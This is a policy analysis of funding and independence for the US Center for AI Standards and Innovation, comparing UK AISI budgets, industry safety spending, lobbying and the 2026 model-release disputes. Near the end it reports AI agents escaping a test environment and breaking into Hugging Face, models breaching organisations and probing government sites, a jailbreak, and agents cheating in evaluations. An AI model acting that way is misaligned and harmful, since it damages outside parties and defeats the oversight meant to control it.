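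Obernolte gave no breakdown of his figure, and when he withdrew the amendment he said it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need. The Institute for Progress had published its estimate in May, so he may have had it in mind. If so, the two figures are not separate estimates. But he had a new reason for urgency, because OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that makes open-source AI tools.

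Kratsios agreed at the hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", but he didn't name an amount. He talked mostly about recruitment. He said the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could bring talented people in for "tours of duty", spells in government before returning to industry or academia.

### What Britain spends

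UK AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), does much of the same technical work as CAISI, so its actual budget is a useful comparison for the estimates. In its research and development plans to 2029/30, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". According to DSIT's annual report (2026), the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff by July 2026.

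Press reports disagree about how far ahead of CAISI this puts it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that UK AISI has almost six times the funding, while the Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British figure. Both are right, depending on which budgets one compares. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate the ratios are:

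| UK AISI budget | CAISI at $10 million | CAISI at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million in 2025/26 (about $89 million) | 8.9 to 1 | 5.9 to 1 |
| £60 million in 2026/27 (about $81 million) | 8.1 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |

The two ratios of UK AISI's budget to CAISI's differ mostly because Transformer counts the Technology Modernization Fund loan as part of CAISI's budget, while the Associated Press counts only the appropriation. The rest of the difference probably comes from the fall in UK AISI's planned budget from £66 million to £60 million. The Associated Press's higher ratio is the better description now that the two years covered by the loan have ended.

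The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI is about to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October. If the government spreads the money evenly over the three years to 2029/30, UK AISI's budget will rise to £100 million a year (about $134 million), over 13 times CAISI's ceiling and well above the $84 million estimate.

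UK AISI's budget also leaves out much of the computing it uses. The institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in national programmes, which it shares with other users. CAISI would have to get similar access or pay for more computing itself.

Even without those machines, UK AISI spends more per technical employee than the Institute for Progress allowed for CAISI. Dividing $81 million by 100 technical staff gives about $810,000 each, compared with about $560,000 in the Institute's estimate. The British figure would be lower if "over 100" means 130, and it also includes policy staff and some research grants. Still, if CAISI's costs are similar to UK AISI's, 150 technical staff could cost more than $84 million.

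### The $850 million comparison

The Institute for Progress also calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its total government budget to it as Britain does. The institute doesn't propose spending that much, but the figure is striking and likely to come up in arguments about CAISI's funding.

An estimate scaled up from UK AISI's budget depends heavily on which national budgets one compares. US federal spending is about $7 trillion a year and British public spending is about £1.3 trillion, or $1.7 trillion, so the American budget is roughly four times as large. Multiplying UK AISI's 2025/26 budget by four gives about $350 million. Getting $850 million would require an American budget nearly ten times the British one, and so a much narrower British total, perhaps one that leaves out most pensions, benefits and debt interest.

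A better ratio wouldn't show what CAISI needs either. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes the same tests in Washington as in London, whatever the size of each government's budget. The United States has more agencies to brief and more leading AI companies to deal with, so CAISI could well need a larger office, but not one that grows in line with the federal budget. The two institutes have also agreed to share research and testing, Transformer notes, so they needn't each do everything.

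### How fast CAISI could use more money

CAISI would not have a 150-person laboratory by the summer even if Congress gave it $84 million next spring. Transformer puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people. CyberScoop reported that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had lost more than 700 positions since Trump returned to office, and that its Information Technology Laboratory was down to 289 people after losing about 89 in a year. A 150-person CAISI would be more than half the size of that laboratory.

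Staff would be hard to find. Because of a "severe shortage of candidates", NIST has recruited for CAISI under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some of the usual hiring steps. The America First Policy Institute complains that hiring across the government is slow and bureaucratic, and the Federation of American Scientists says federal rules make it hard for the Commerce Department to recruit and keep technical experts. A larger appropriation would let CAISI fill more posts, but it wouldn't by itself raise the legal limits on pay.

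Some people will accept the low pay, though it's much easier to find a few dozen of them than 150. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and Transformer reports that many people regard the centre's technical staff as among the best in Washington. The centre can also take guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which may suit people who want to help for a year without a government career.

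At the end of September, NIST's careers page listed two of CAISI's main teams, the one that evaluates frontier models and the one that manages partnerships, as "not hiring at this time". The stopgap budget may be one reason. The centre has also lacked a permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, ABC News reported, and the head of NIST is doing both jobs. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA. A small office that is losing managers will struggle to interview and train many new people.

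NIST's plan to add 34 posts for $16 million gives some idea of a manageable pace. If CAISI's $11 million budget grew by $16 million every year, it would reach $27 million in FY2027, $43 million in FY2028 and $59 million in FY2029, and would pass $84 million in FY2031. At twice that pace, it would pass $84 million in FY2029. UK AISI began in 2023 and reached 100 technical staff in less than three years, so the faster schedule is possible under good conditions.

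CAISI could use some of the money sooner by buying computing or hiring outside specialists on contract instead of waiting to fill permanent posts, although its staff would need time to supervise the contracts. The Institute for Progress suggests paying for one-off investments from a Commerce Department fund for non-recurring expenses, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. It also proposes moving money within NIST's research account. Appropriators would probably have to agree to that, since they capped CAISI's share.

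An $84 million budget in FY2027 would therefore probably leave a lot of money unspent at first. But CAISI can't hire more staff without money to pay them, so its current size isn't a good reason to keep its budget at $10 million. UK AISI has long-term funding commitments, while CAISI depends on stopgap funding. Because NIST can carry unspent money forward, Congress could provide the money before CAISI has hired everyone, which would give applicants some assurance that their jobs would last.

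## Whether taxpayers or companies should pay for safety research

Even if CAISI needs more money, taxpayers may not have to provide it. American AI companies attracted about $194 billion of venture capital in 2025, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. The Institute for Progress recommends $84 million a year for CAISI, about 0.04 per cent of that sum. Companies can afford to study the dangers of their own products, so the case for public money depends on whether they have enough reason to do it.

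### Why companies may spend too little

If someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. The developer may face lawsuits and lose customers, but it is unlikely to pay for every cancelled operation. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to spend less on preventing it than would be best for society.

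Safety research is also hard to sell. Once a company publishes a good way to find backdoors in AI models, its rivals can use the method for free. The company could keep the method secret, but then other companies' models would stay vulnerable. Economists call such knowledge a public good, because any number of people can use it at once and it is hard to make them all pay.

Suppose $10 million of research would cut the chance of a $10 billion AI accident from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The expected gain to society would be 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is ten times the cost of the research. A developer that would bear 5 per cent of the damage would expect to gain only $5 million, half the cost of the research, so it wouldn't fund it.

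Now suppose five developers would each bear 5 per cent, because an accident with any company's model would scare customers away from all of them. Together they would gain $25 million, so each could pay $2 million towards the cost and come out ahead. But each would do better if the other four paid. Even if they cooperated, they would turn down a similar project costing $30 million, even though it would benefit society more than it cost.

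Liability law could lead companies to fund some of the safety research that the government would otherwise pay for. If a court would make the first developer pay for half of the damage, the developer's expected gain from the research would be $50 million, and it would fund the research itself. Liability works less well if the damage exceeds the company's assets or if nobody can prove which model an attacker used.

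The example also assumes that the research works. If the same $10 million cut the chance of an accident by only 0.05 percentage points, society would gain $5 million and taxpayers would lose money. Nobody can measure such small changes in the risk of a rare disaster. The argument is a good reason to expect companies to spend too little, but Congress can't use it to work out how much to spend.

The government also has reason to pay because its own decisions, such as how strictly to control chip exports, depend on knowing what AI systems can do. This would be true even if developers spent the right amount on safety. The Institute for Progress says that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know secret, and that briefings for policymakers tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Developers also have a stake in the answers to questions such as how far Chinese models lag behind American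 ones.

Public information about the leading models is getting worse in some ways. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that frontier labs had stopped reporting how many parameters their models have, a rough measure of size. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties told House leaders that the country could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. They pointed out that OpenAI hadn't known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

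### What companies, donors and governments spend

Developers rarely publish safety budgets, so outsiders have to estimate them from other evidence. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing and wrote that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She called investment in these roles a "rounding error" compared with the money for making models more powerful.

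Her estimate gives a very rough idea of the cost. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. With a cap of about $195,000 and a plane that seats 300 researchers, their pay would total between $117 million and $293 million a year, excluding computing costs. The companies could therefore be spending 12 to 29 times CAISI's ceiling on safety staff, which would still be very little by their own standards.

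The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures safety work as a share of each company's publications. Its author warns that this share may have little to do with how much effort a company puts into safety, and that seems right. Companies like to publish safety findings and keep profitable methods secret, so a high share could partly reflect secrecy about their other research.

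The available figures count quite different things:

| Who pays | Amount | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | perhaps $117 million to $293 million a year | pay for people in safety roles, based on Olson's estimate |
| Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving | about $40 million planned over five months in 2025 | technical research in 21 areas chosen by the funder |
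| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | part of a $25 billion pledge made in October 2025 | "AI resilience"; the pledge also covers health |
| US government, FY2026 | up to $10 million for CAISI, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work | mostly national security testing at CAISI; all AI measurement and standards at NIST |
| UK government, 2025/26 | £66 million | the whole budget of UK AISI, including policy staff and some grants |

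Adding up the figures in the table would be misleading. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is by far the largest, but it has no deadline and no fixed share for AI. Private promises can also fall through. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team that would work out how to control superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team the following year.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

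Developers have the models, the people who built them and the computers to run them. They also have far more money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 37 times what the federal government spent on AI research outside defence in FY2025, according to *One Company Just Raised 37 Times the Entire Federal AI Research Budget* (Griffin, 2026). The comparison is loose because it sets several years of a company's funding against one year of government spending, but no plausible correction would put the government ahead.

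It may also be unfair to make taxpayers fund safety research, since people who make a risky product usually have to pay to make it safe. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised a similar concern in a letter to OpenAI about its financing, though she wasn't writing about safety research. She worried that taxpayers could end up "on the hook for OpenAI's bills while executives and shareholders reap the profits".

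Supporters of public funding can accept all of this and still doubt that the companies will pay. According to the same letter, OpenAI had a net loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. A company losing money that quickly will be under pressure to cut work that doesn't bring in revenue.

Companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe. A hospital won't buy a medical assistant that gives harmful advice, nor will a bank buy an agent that misspends its customers' money. A developer with a reputation for such failures will lose sales and may be sued. These incentives are strong when the customer suffers the harm and can see who caused it, but much weaker when the victim is a stranger. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails gains almost nothing from research that stops another user from getting help with a pathogen.

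Public money may also replace private money. If CAISI finds weaknesses free of charge, a developer can shrink its own testing team. If CAISI spends $10 million on tests and developers cut $6 million from theirs, total spending on testing rises by only $4 million. Hiring experts away from companies' safety teams has a similar effect, and because there are so few of these experts, this may be the best argument against expanding CAISI rapidly.

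Paul Dabbar, then the nominee for deputy commerce secretary, told senators in 2025 that federal spending should work like venture capital and spur private-sector activity, according to a hearing transcript on Dailymotion. There is some evidence that it can. The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied defence research in rich countries and found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to a rise of about 5 per cent in privately funded research. But governments mostly pay defence companies to develop new technology, which is quite different from testing products that companies have already built. CAISI can reduce the risk that it will replace private work by concentrating on tests that need classified knowledge or comparisons between rival companies.

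Some safety research also makes models more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, who is now at CAISI, wanted models to do what people intend, so they helped develop a way to train models on people's judgements of the models' behaviour. The method later helped turn language models into popular products, and taxpayers could reasonably ask why they should fund the next method like it. Supporters of federal funding answer that the government can choose projects with little commercial value and publish the results for everyone.

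That answer fits poorly with an argument supporters often make for the funding. The Federation of American Scientists argues that better testing would make AI more reliable, which would increase adoption and exports. If so, companies would profit from the testing and should be willing to pay for much of it. The argument for public money is strongest for tests of weapons risks, because good results on those tests do little to increase sales.

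The government ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion in FY2025, and even a cheap programme has to compete with others for money. At a January 2026 hearing, Kratsios defended the president's attempts to "right-size" the federal budget, including the proposed cut to NIST, according to the American Institute of Physics. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, replied that the cuts were "destroying our research capacity" while the government talked about leading in AI.

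Funding CAISI at $84 million would add almost nothing to the deficit. But supporters of nearly every small programme can make that argument, and larger requests are coming. A *Washington Examiner* opinion piece, *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026), calls for about 36 times as much.

### Republican fears about speech and regulation

Some Republicans object instead that the money could pay for censorship. At Dabbar's nomination hearing, Cruz said that under Biden, NIST and the AI Safety Institute had copied the worst of European tech regulation, policing "misinformation" in the name of measuring AI. He asked how Dabbar would "eliminate Trojan horse social policy". Dabbar said NIST should probably stick to what it does well, such as standards and measurement. Cruz's September 2025 legislative framework also lists an overhaul of NIST's AI goals under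 free speech, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

His committee, Senate Commerce, set out the argument at length in *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*. In its guidance on generative AI, NIST told developers to manage risks such as hateful content, harmful bias and large-scale disinformation. NIST would then test for such problems through a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. The Biden administration had also widened the meaning of red-teaming, originally a simulated attack to find security holes, to include a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The committee concluded that NIST and the administration "had begun to establish a censorship apparatus for AI".

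The report compares this with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which Congress created unanimously in 2018 to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. According to the committee, the agency later pressed social media companies to remove lawful posts. An agency with a narrow, popular purpose could thus acquire a wider one. This is the more troubling part of the argument for CAISI's supporters, because it doesn't depend on anything NIST has done.

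The cybersecurity agency's officials deny censoring anyone. They say they helped states notify companies about misinformation but never told the companies to act on it, MeriTalk reported. NIST's programme covered hateful speech as part of a broader effort to reduce harm and discrimination. The committee itself describes work that was only beginning and was "capable of" censorship. CAISI's supporters can add that the Commerce Department has since turned the centre towards national security with its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

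Kratsios made a related charge at a Senate hearing in September 2025. He said the previous administration wanted only "a small handful of large language model builders" that it "could control through standard setting at NIST", according to the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). He was answering Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, whose staff had asked ChatGPT whether God is real and got the answer "no". Schmitt wondered whether disclosure requirements or audit standards might help with such bias. Kratsios said the administration would buy only "truth seeking and accurate" models, and that this gave it "a lot of leverage" over developers.

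So officials of either party may be tempted to influence what models say. A law that confines CAISI to security risks, whoever is president, is probably the best reply to the speech objection. Cruz's committee asks for something close to this. It wants Congress to limit CAISI before considering any new AI regulation, and doesn't ask Congress to abolish the centre.

Cruz also worries that testing will lead to regulation that protects big companies. In July 2024 he said AI companies exaggerate the dangers, place former employees in government and then applaud the new agencies that result. He called this "regulatory capture" and said the existential dangers were "all theoretical", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. In a later complaint about a foreign research centre, he said companies were expected to treat a draft NIST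 guide on misuse as a regulatory framework, according to the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, as supporters point out, but lawmakers can give it legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, offers a defence to some companies that discover their own violations while following the same generative AI guidance that Cruz's committee criticised.

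Supporters have a stronger argument about the dangers. In the same 2024 speech, Cruz named cybersecurity as a risk worth guarding against, and the attack on Hugging Face was a real example of that risk, though not an existential disaster. His fear of capture also gives him a reason to want government testers who don't depend on companies for their expertise. Other Republicans now support funding them. Babin said in June 2026 that he "fully" supported amendments to raise CAISI's authorised budget and that the right figure might be even higher.

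### Who lobbies for more public money

OpenAI is the most prominent company asking for federal money for AI testing. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making a stronger CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman went to Washington the same week in June to ask for more testing money and more scientists at the Commerce Department. He also opposed requiring government approval of new models. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes the request as "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them". Three months later, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*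 (2026).

OpenAI has a lot to gain from a well-funded CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* reports that government scientists already help the company find security problems. According to Government Technology, tech lobbyists have pushed for a federal testing protocol, which would amount to a government-backed certificate that a company could show its customers. A strong federal tester would also make it easier for Congress to override state rules, which OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports for frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists.

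OpenAI would also rather deal with CAISI than with the National Security Agency, which Trump put in charge in June of evaluating some risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* says CAISI needs resources and expertise before it takes on "significant new responsibilities". This is sensible advice for any small agency, but it would also delay CAISI from being able to demand much of OpenAI.

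None of this makes the request wrong. In the invented example, every developer gained from research that made its rivals' models safer, and OpenAI has the same reason to want taxpayers to fund such research.

Coalitions wrote to House appropriators in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 letter, published by Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy advocacy group, had 24 signatories and asked for the extra $47.7 million that NIST had sought a year earlier. The 2026 letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), came from 26 organisations and asked for more than the previous year's amounts without naming a figure. Anthropic signed only the 2025 letter.

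They also changed their argument in the second letter, written to Congress after Trump's AI Action Plan came out. They put less weight on preventing misuse of AI by people who would harm public safety and national security and more on America's technological edge, and they promised to help carry out the plan.

The signatories have different interests. Carnegie Mellon, which signed both letters, and Berkeley, which signed the second, could win research grants. Carnegie Mellon already runs the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre with about 700 staff and $130 million a year, and could bid to run a similar one for AI. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, could receive contracts. Workday, which sells business software with AI features, would benefit from standards that reassure its customers. Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks, could gain business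 if more companies adopt NIST's guidance.

The advocacy groups have less money but more influence at stake. Americans for Responsible Innovation has complained that the administration showed an unpublished testing framework to only a few companies, according to Mint's *Trump accuses Congress of seeking to regulate AI industry 'out of business'*. A larger public testing office would give such groups better evidence to use against the companies.

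### Other ways to pay

Congress could charge AI developers for safety research. Drug companies already pay fees that fund well over half of the Food and Drug Administration's work on human medicines. If six leading developers split an $84 million annual budget equally, each would pay $14 million, a small expense for any of them.

Companies submit most closed American models to CAISI for testing voluntarily, so a fee for taking part would give them a reason to stop. To prevent that, Congress would have to charge every developer above a certain size, whether or not it volunteered. Supporters of light-touch regulation want to avoid binding duties of that kind. Taxpayers would probably still have to pay for testing Chinese models, since DeepSeek, for example, is unlikely to pay the fee.

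Fees would also make CAISI depend on the companies it tests. With six equal payers, losing one would cut its income by a sixth, and managers might hesitate to issue a damaging report. The drug agency negotiates its fee programme with industry every five years, which gives companies a say in how quickly it reviews their products. Congress could reduce the risk by setting the fee in law, sending the money to the Treasury and funding CAISI separately, but the centre would then have to wait for appropriations again.

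Companies could instead pay private testers directly. Lutnick favoured something like this in March 2025, saying that security evaluation has "got to go through the industry", according to Benzinga's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Sounds Alarm on AI Threats*. Credit rating agencies are paid in a similar way, mostly by the issuers whose bonds they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments, partly because an issuer could take its business to another agency.

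The Institute for Progress recommends a NIST foundation, a nonprofit that could accept money from companies and donors. Congress could create it by passing the EPIC Act. The foundation would pay for things that federal rules make difficult, such as large fellowship programmes and partnerships with industry, but the institute says CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that a foundation couldn't supply technical staff on the scale the Commerce Department needs. It prefers its own proposal for a national AI laboratory, which would be run by an outside organisation and could pay staff more than the civil service does. Taxpayers would still fund the laboratory, and such laboratories have recently taken about 18 months to set up.

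A foundation also gives donors a way to influence research in which they have a stake. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health ended a $100 million trial on the health effects of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had agreed to provide most of the money through the agency's foundation, and an internal inquiry found that staff had sought the companies' support while planning the study. An AI developer could compromise safety research in a similar way by funding tests that its own models were likely to pass.

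Philanthropists could also fund the research. Most of them don't sell AI models, but they have opinions about AI and sometimes investments in it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz objected to their influence in a letter to Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, citing a press report on a "billionaire-backed" network of AI advisers in Washington. If donors paid the salaries of CAISI's testers, a future Congress could use that to dismiss the testers' findings.

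The risk is smaller when donors add to a public research competition and have no say in who wins. The National Science Foundation's partly donor-funded safety competition could work this way. UK AISI has gone further with its Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Company funding may be acceptable for basic research that anyone can check, but it would be much harder to defend for a test used to decide whether Anthropic's next model is dangerous.

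## What money cannot supply: access, authority and independence

Before a CAISI test affects a government decision, the developer usually has to give the centre access to the model, staff have to run the test and report what they found, and an official with legal power has to act on the report. Money mostly pays for the testing. With $84 million instead of $10 million, CAISI could run much better tests, but a developer could still refuse to hand over its model, and officials could still ignore the results or keep them secret. Sometimes no official needs to act, because the developer fixes the problem as soon as the testers point it out.

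Developers of closed American models can choose whether to give the government access to them. In an executive order on 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A company can legally decline, but it might worry about other consequences, given what happened to Anthropic ten days after the order.

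The same order gave the most sensitive tests to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking ability. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, they had to consult NIST's director about the tests. But the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, and NIST is not among the bodies he must consult about that decision. CAISI could therefore build the government's best hacking test and still have no formal say in which models count as dangerous enough to review.

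The White House reportedly finished the framework on time in August but did not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. CNA reported in October that CAISI had a role in the framework.

### The June release decisions

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five Democratic senators sent to the administration in August, describes these events.

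The warning that led to the order reportedly came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he thought the jailbreak was too narrow to justify withdrawing them, and the department then imposed the controls.

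After two weeks of negotiation, Commerce let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said it had added a safeguard that blocked the jailbreak, and Lutnick warned that his department could reconsider.

In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations vetted by the White House, although it had planned an unrestricted release and no order had been published. Lau and colleagues report that the company acted at the White House's request, after consulting the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

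CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in either decision, according to Transformer. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the Anthropic model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

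If that account is right, CAISI had access, ran its tests and talked to the right people, but the decision-makers relied on other things. The account is a journalist's reconstruction, based partly on anonymous sources, and nobody can confirm it from the public record because Commerce never published its reasoning. The senators asked the administration which offices evaluate models and which ones decide, and asked it to explain the role of CAISI, among others.

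More money would not have given Fall a vote, but better use of his staff might have saved time. White House officials at first told WIRED that they would let the models return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. A technical office that the officials trusted could have told them so on the first day and suggested a standard that a company might be able to meet.

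The government also lacked a suitable legal power. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but in this case they cut off Americans too. Dean Ball, who was the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the conditions for approval kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself". The senators wanted a law with public criteria, deadlines and a way for companies to appeal.

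Elected officials have a better claim than CAISI's few dozen scientists to decide whether to block a model, because withdrawing a product that people around the world use affects trade and foreign relations as well as safety. If CAISI could block releases, it would also have trouble getting models voluntarily, since a company that handed one over would risk losing its launch. Congress would then have to make access compulsory too, and CAISI would become the kind of licensing body that supporters of light-touch regulation oppose.

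### Changes of director

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently Anthropic, lost the job in April within days of getting it. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official said the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still onboarding. A department spokesman confirmed on the record that Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, would be the next director.

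The Washington Post gave another reason. It reported that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a summary by MeriTalk. Transformer says he was four days into the job. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

The two versions agree that Burns's appointment ended almost immediately. They may not conflict over whether he had started, since a new employee can spend the first week on paperwork. They differ over who made the decision and why. The explanation involving Anthropic comes from unnamed sources and fits the timing of the dispute with the company, but it requires the White House to have overlooked his most recent employer.

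Fall resigned after three months. Commerce confirmed this on 20 July and named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An unnamed Commerce official said the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. It expected to announce a successor in the coming weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director on 8 November, when ABC News published the Associated Press's account.

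In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cited public reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. The evidence is much weaker for Fall than for Burns. Neither Commerce nor Axios described Fall's departure as anything but a resignation.

The people who know most about testing frontier models tend to come from the companies that build them. If the president's quarrel with one of those companies can end an appointment in a few days, many good candidates will stay away, or at least wait for a different president, and a bigger salary budget would not solve that problem.

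### The halt in published reports

Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, instructed CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the new executive order (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, republished by the Hindustan Times). The same people said CAISI was still testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her published reply neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

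The same sources said the White House had told CAISI to take down a May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer also reports that the text disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation, so the removal is easier to establish than the reason for it.

The halt was partial. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, after the reported instruction. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", but that wasn't true of the whole summer.

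Both of those reports covered Chinese models, so the administration may have restricted reports on American ones more tightly. The text of the instruction isn't public, so this can't be confirmed. Even the work on Chinese models seems to have narrowed. Khanna (2026) complained, citing press reports, that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, although the centre was supposed to study both under Trump's AI Action Plan. It isn't clear whether the centre stopped running those tests or only stopped publishing the results.

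There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and companies may share information only if the testers protect it. But CAISI could often publish a score and a general description without the dangerous details. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's work on cyber threats but still asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and had given outside researchers something to build on (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

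The halt also weakens part of the case for a bigger budget. NIST promised twice as many published reports in its request for more money. If officials can stop publication with an instruction that nobody outside the government has seen, Congress could pay for all the reports and the public might get none of them. The test results could still be useful to the agencies that received them, but taxpayers and most members of Congress would have no way to tell.

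### When developers' own agents got out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network without instructions to do so. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The Associated Press connected the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

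After these incidents, supporters of CAISI, who had mostly had to argue from laboratory tests and predictions, could point to a real company whose systems an AI developer's agents had attacked. Obernolte said the OpenAI attack underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reported. House Democrats called for the heads of major AI companies to appear before Congress (Bublé, 2026, *House Dems Seek AI Hearings After OpenAI, Anthropic Hacks*). Lau and colleagues report that in November, members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to assess such incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

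None of this shows that CAISI's small budget caused the incidents or that a larger one would have prevented them. OpenAI was running its own evaluation on its own computers. CAISI mainly tests models that developers choose to submit, and even with $100 million a year it would have had no right to inspect OpenAI's evaluation. A duty to report incidents, or a right for outsiders to examine how companies use their models internally, would address the problem more directly than a larger budget.

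The argument for spending more on research into agents is stronger. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that nobody has a standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who only checks whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. Finding such mistakes means examining every step the agent took, which takes a lot of staff time. CAISI has already published some research on agents that cheat in evaluations.

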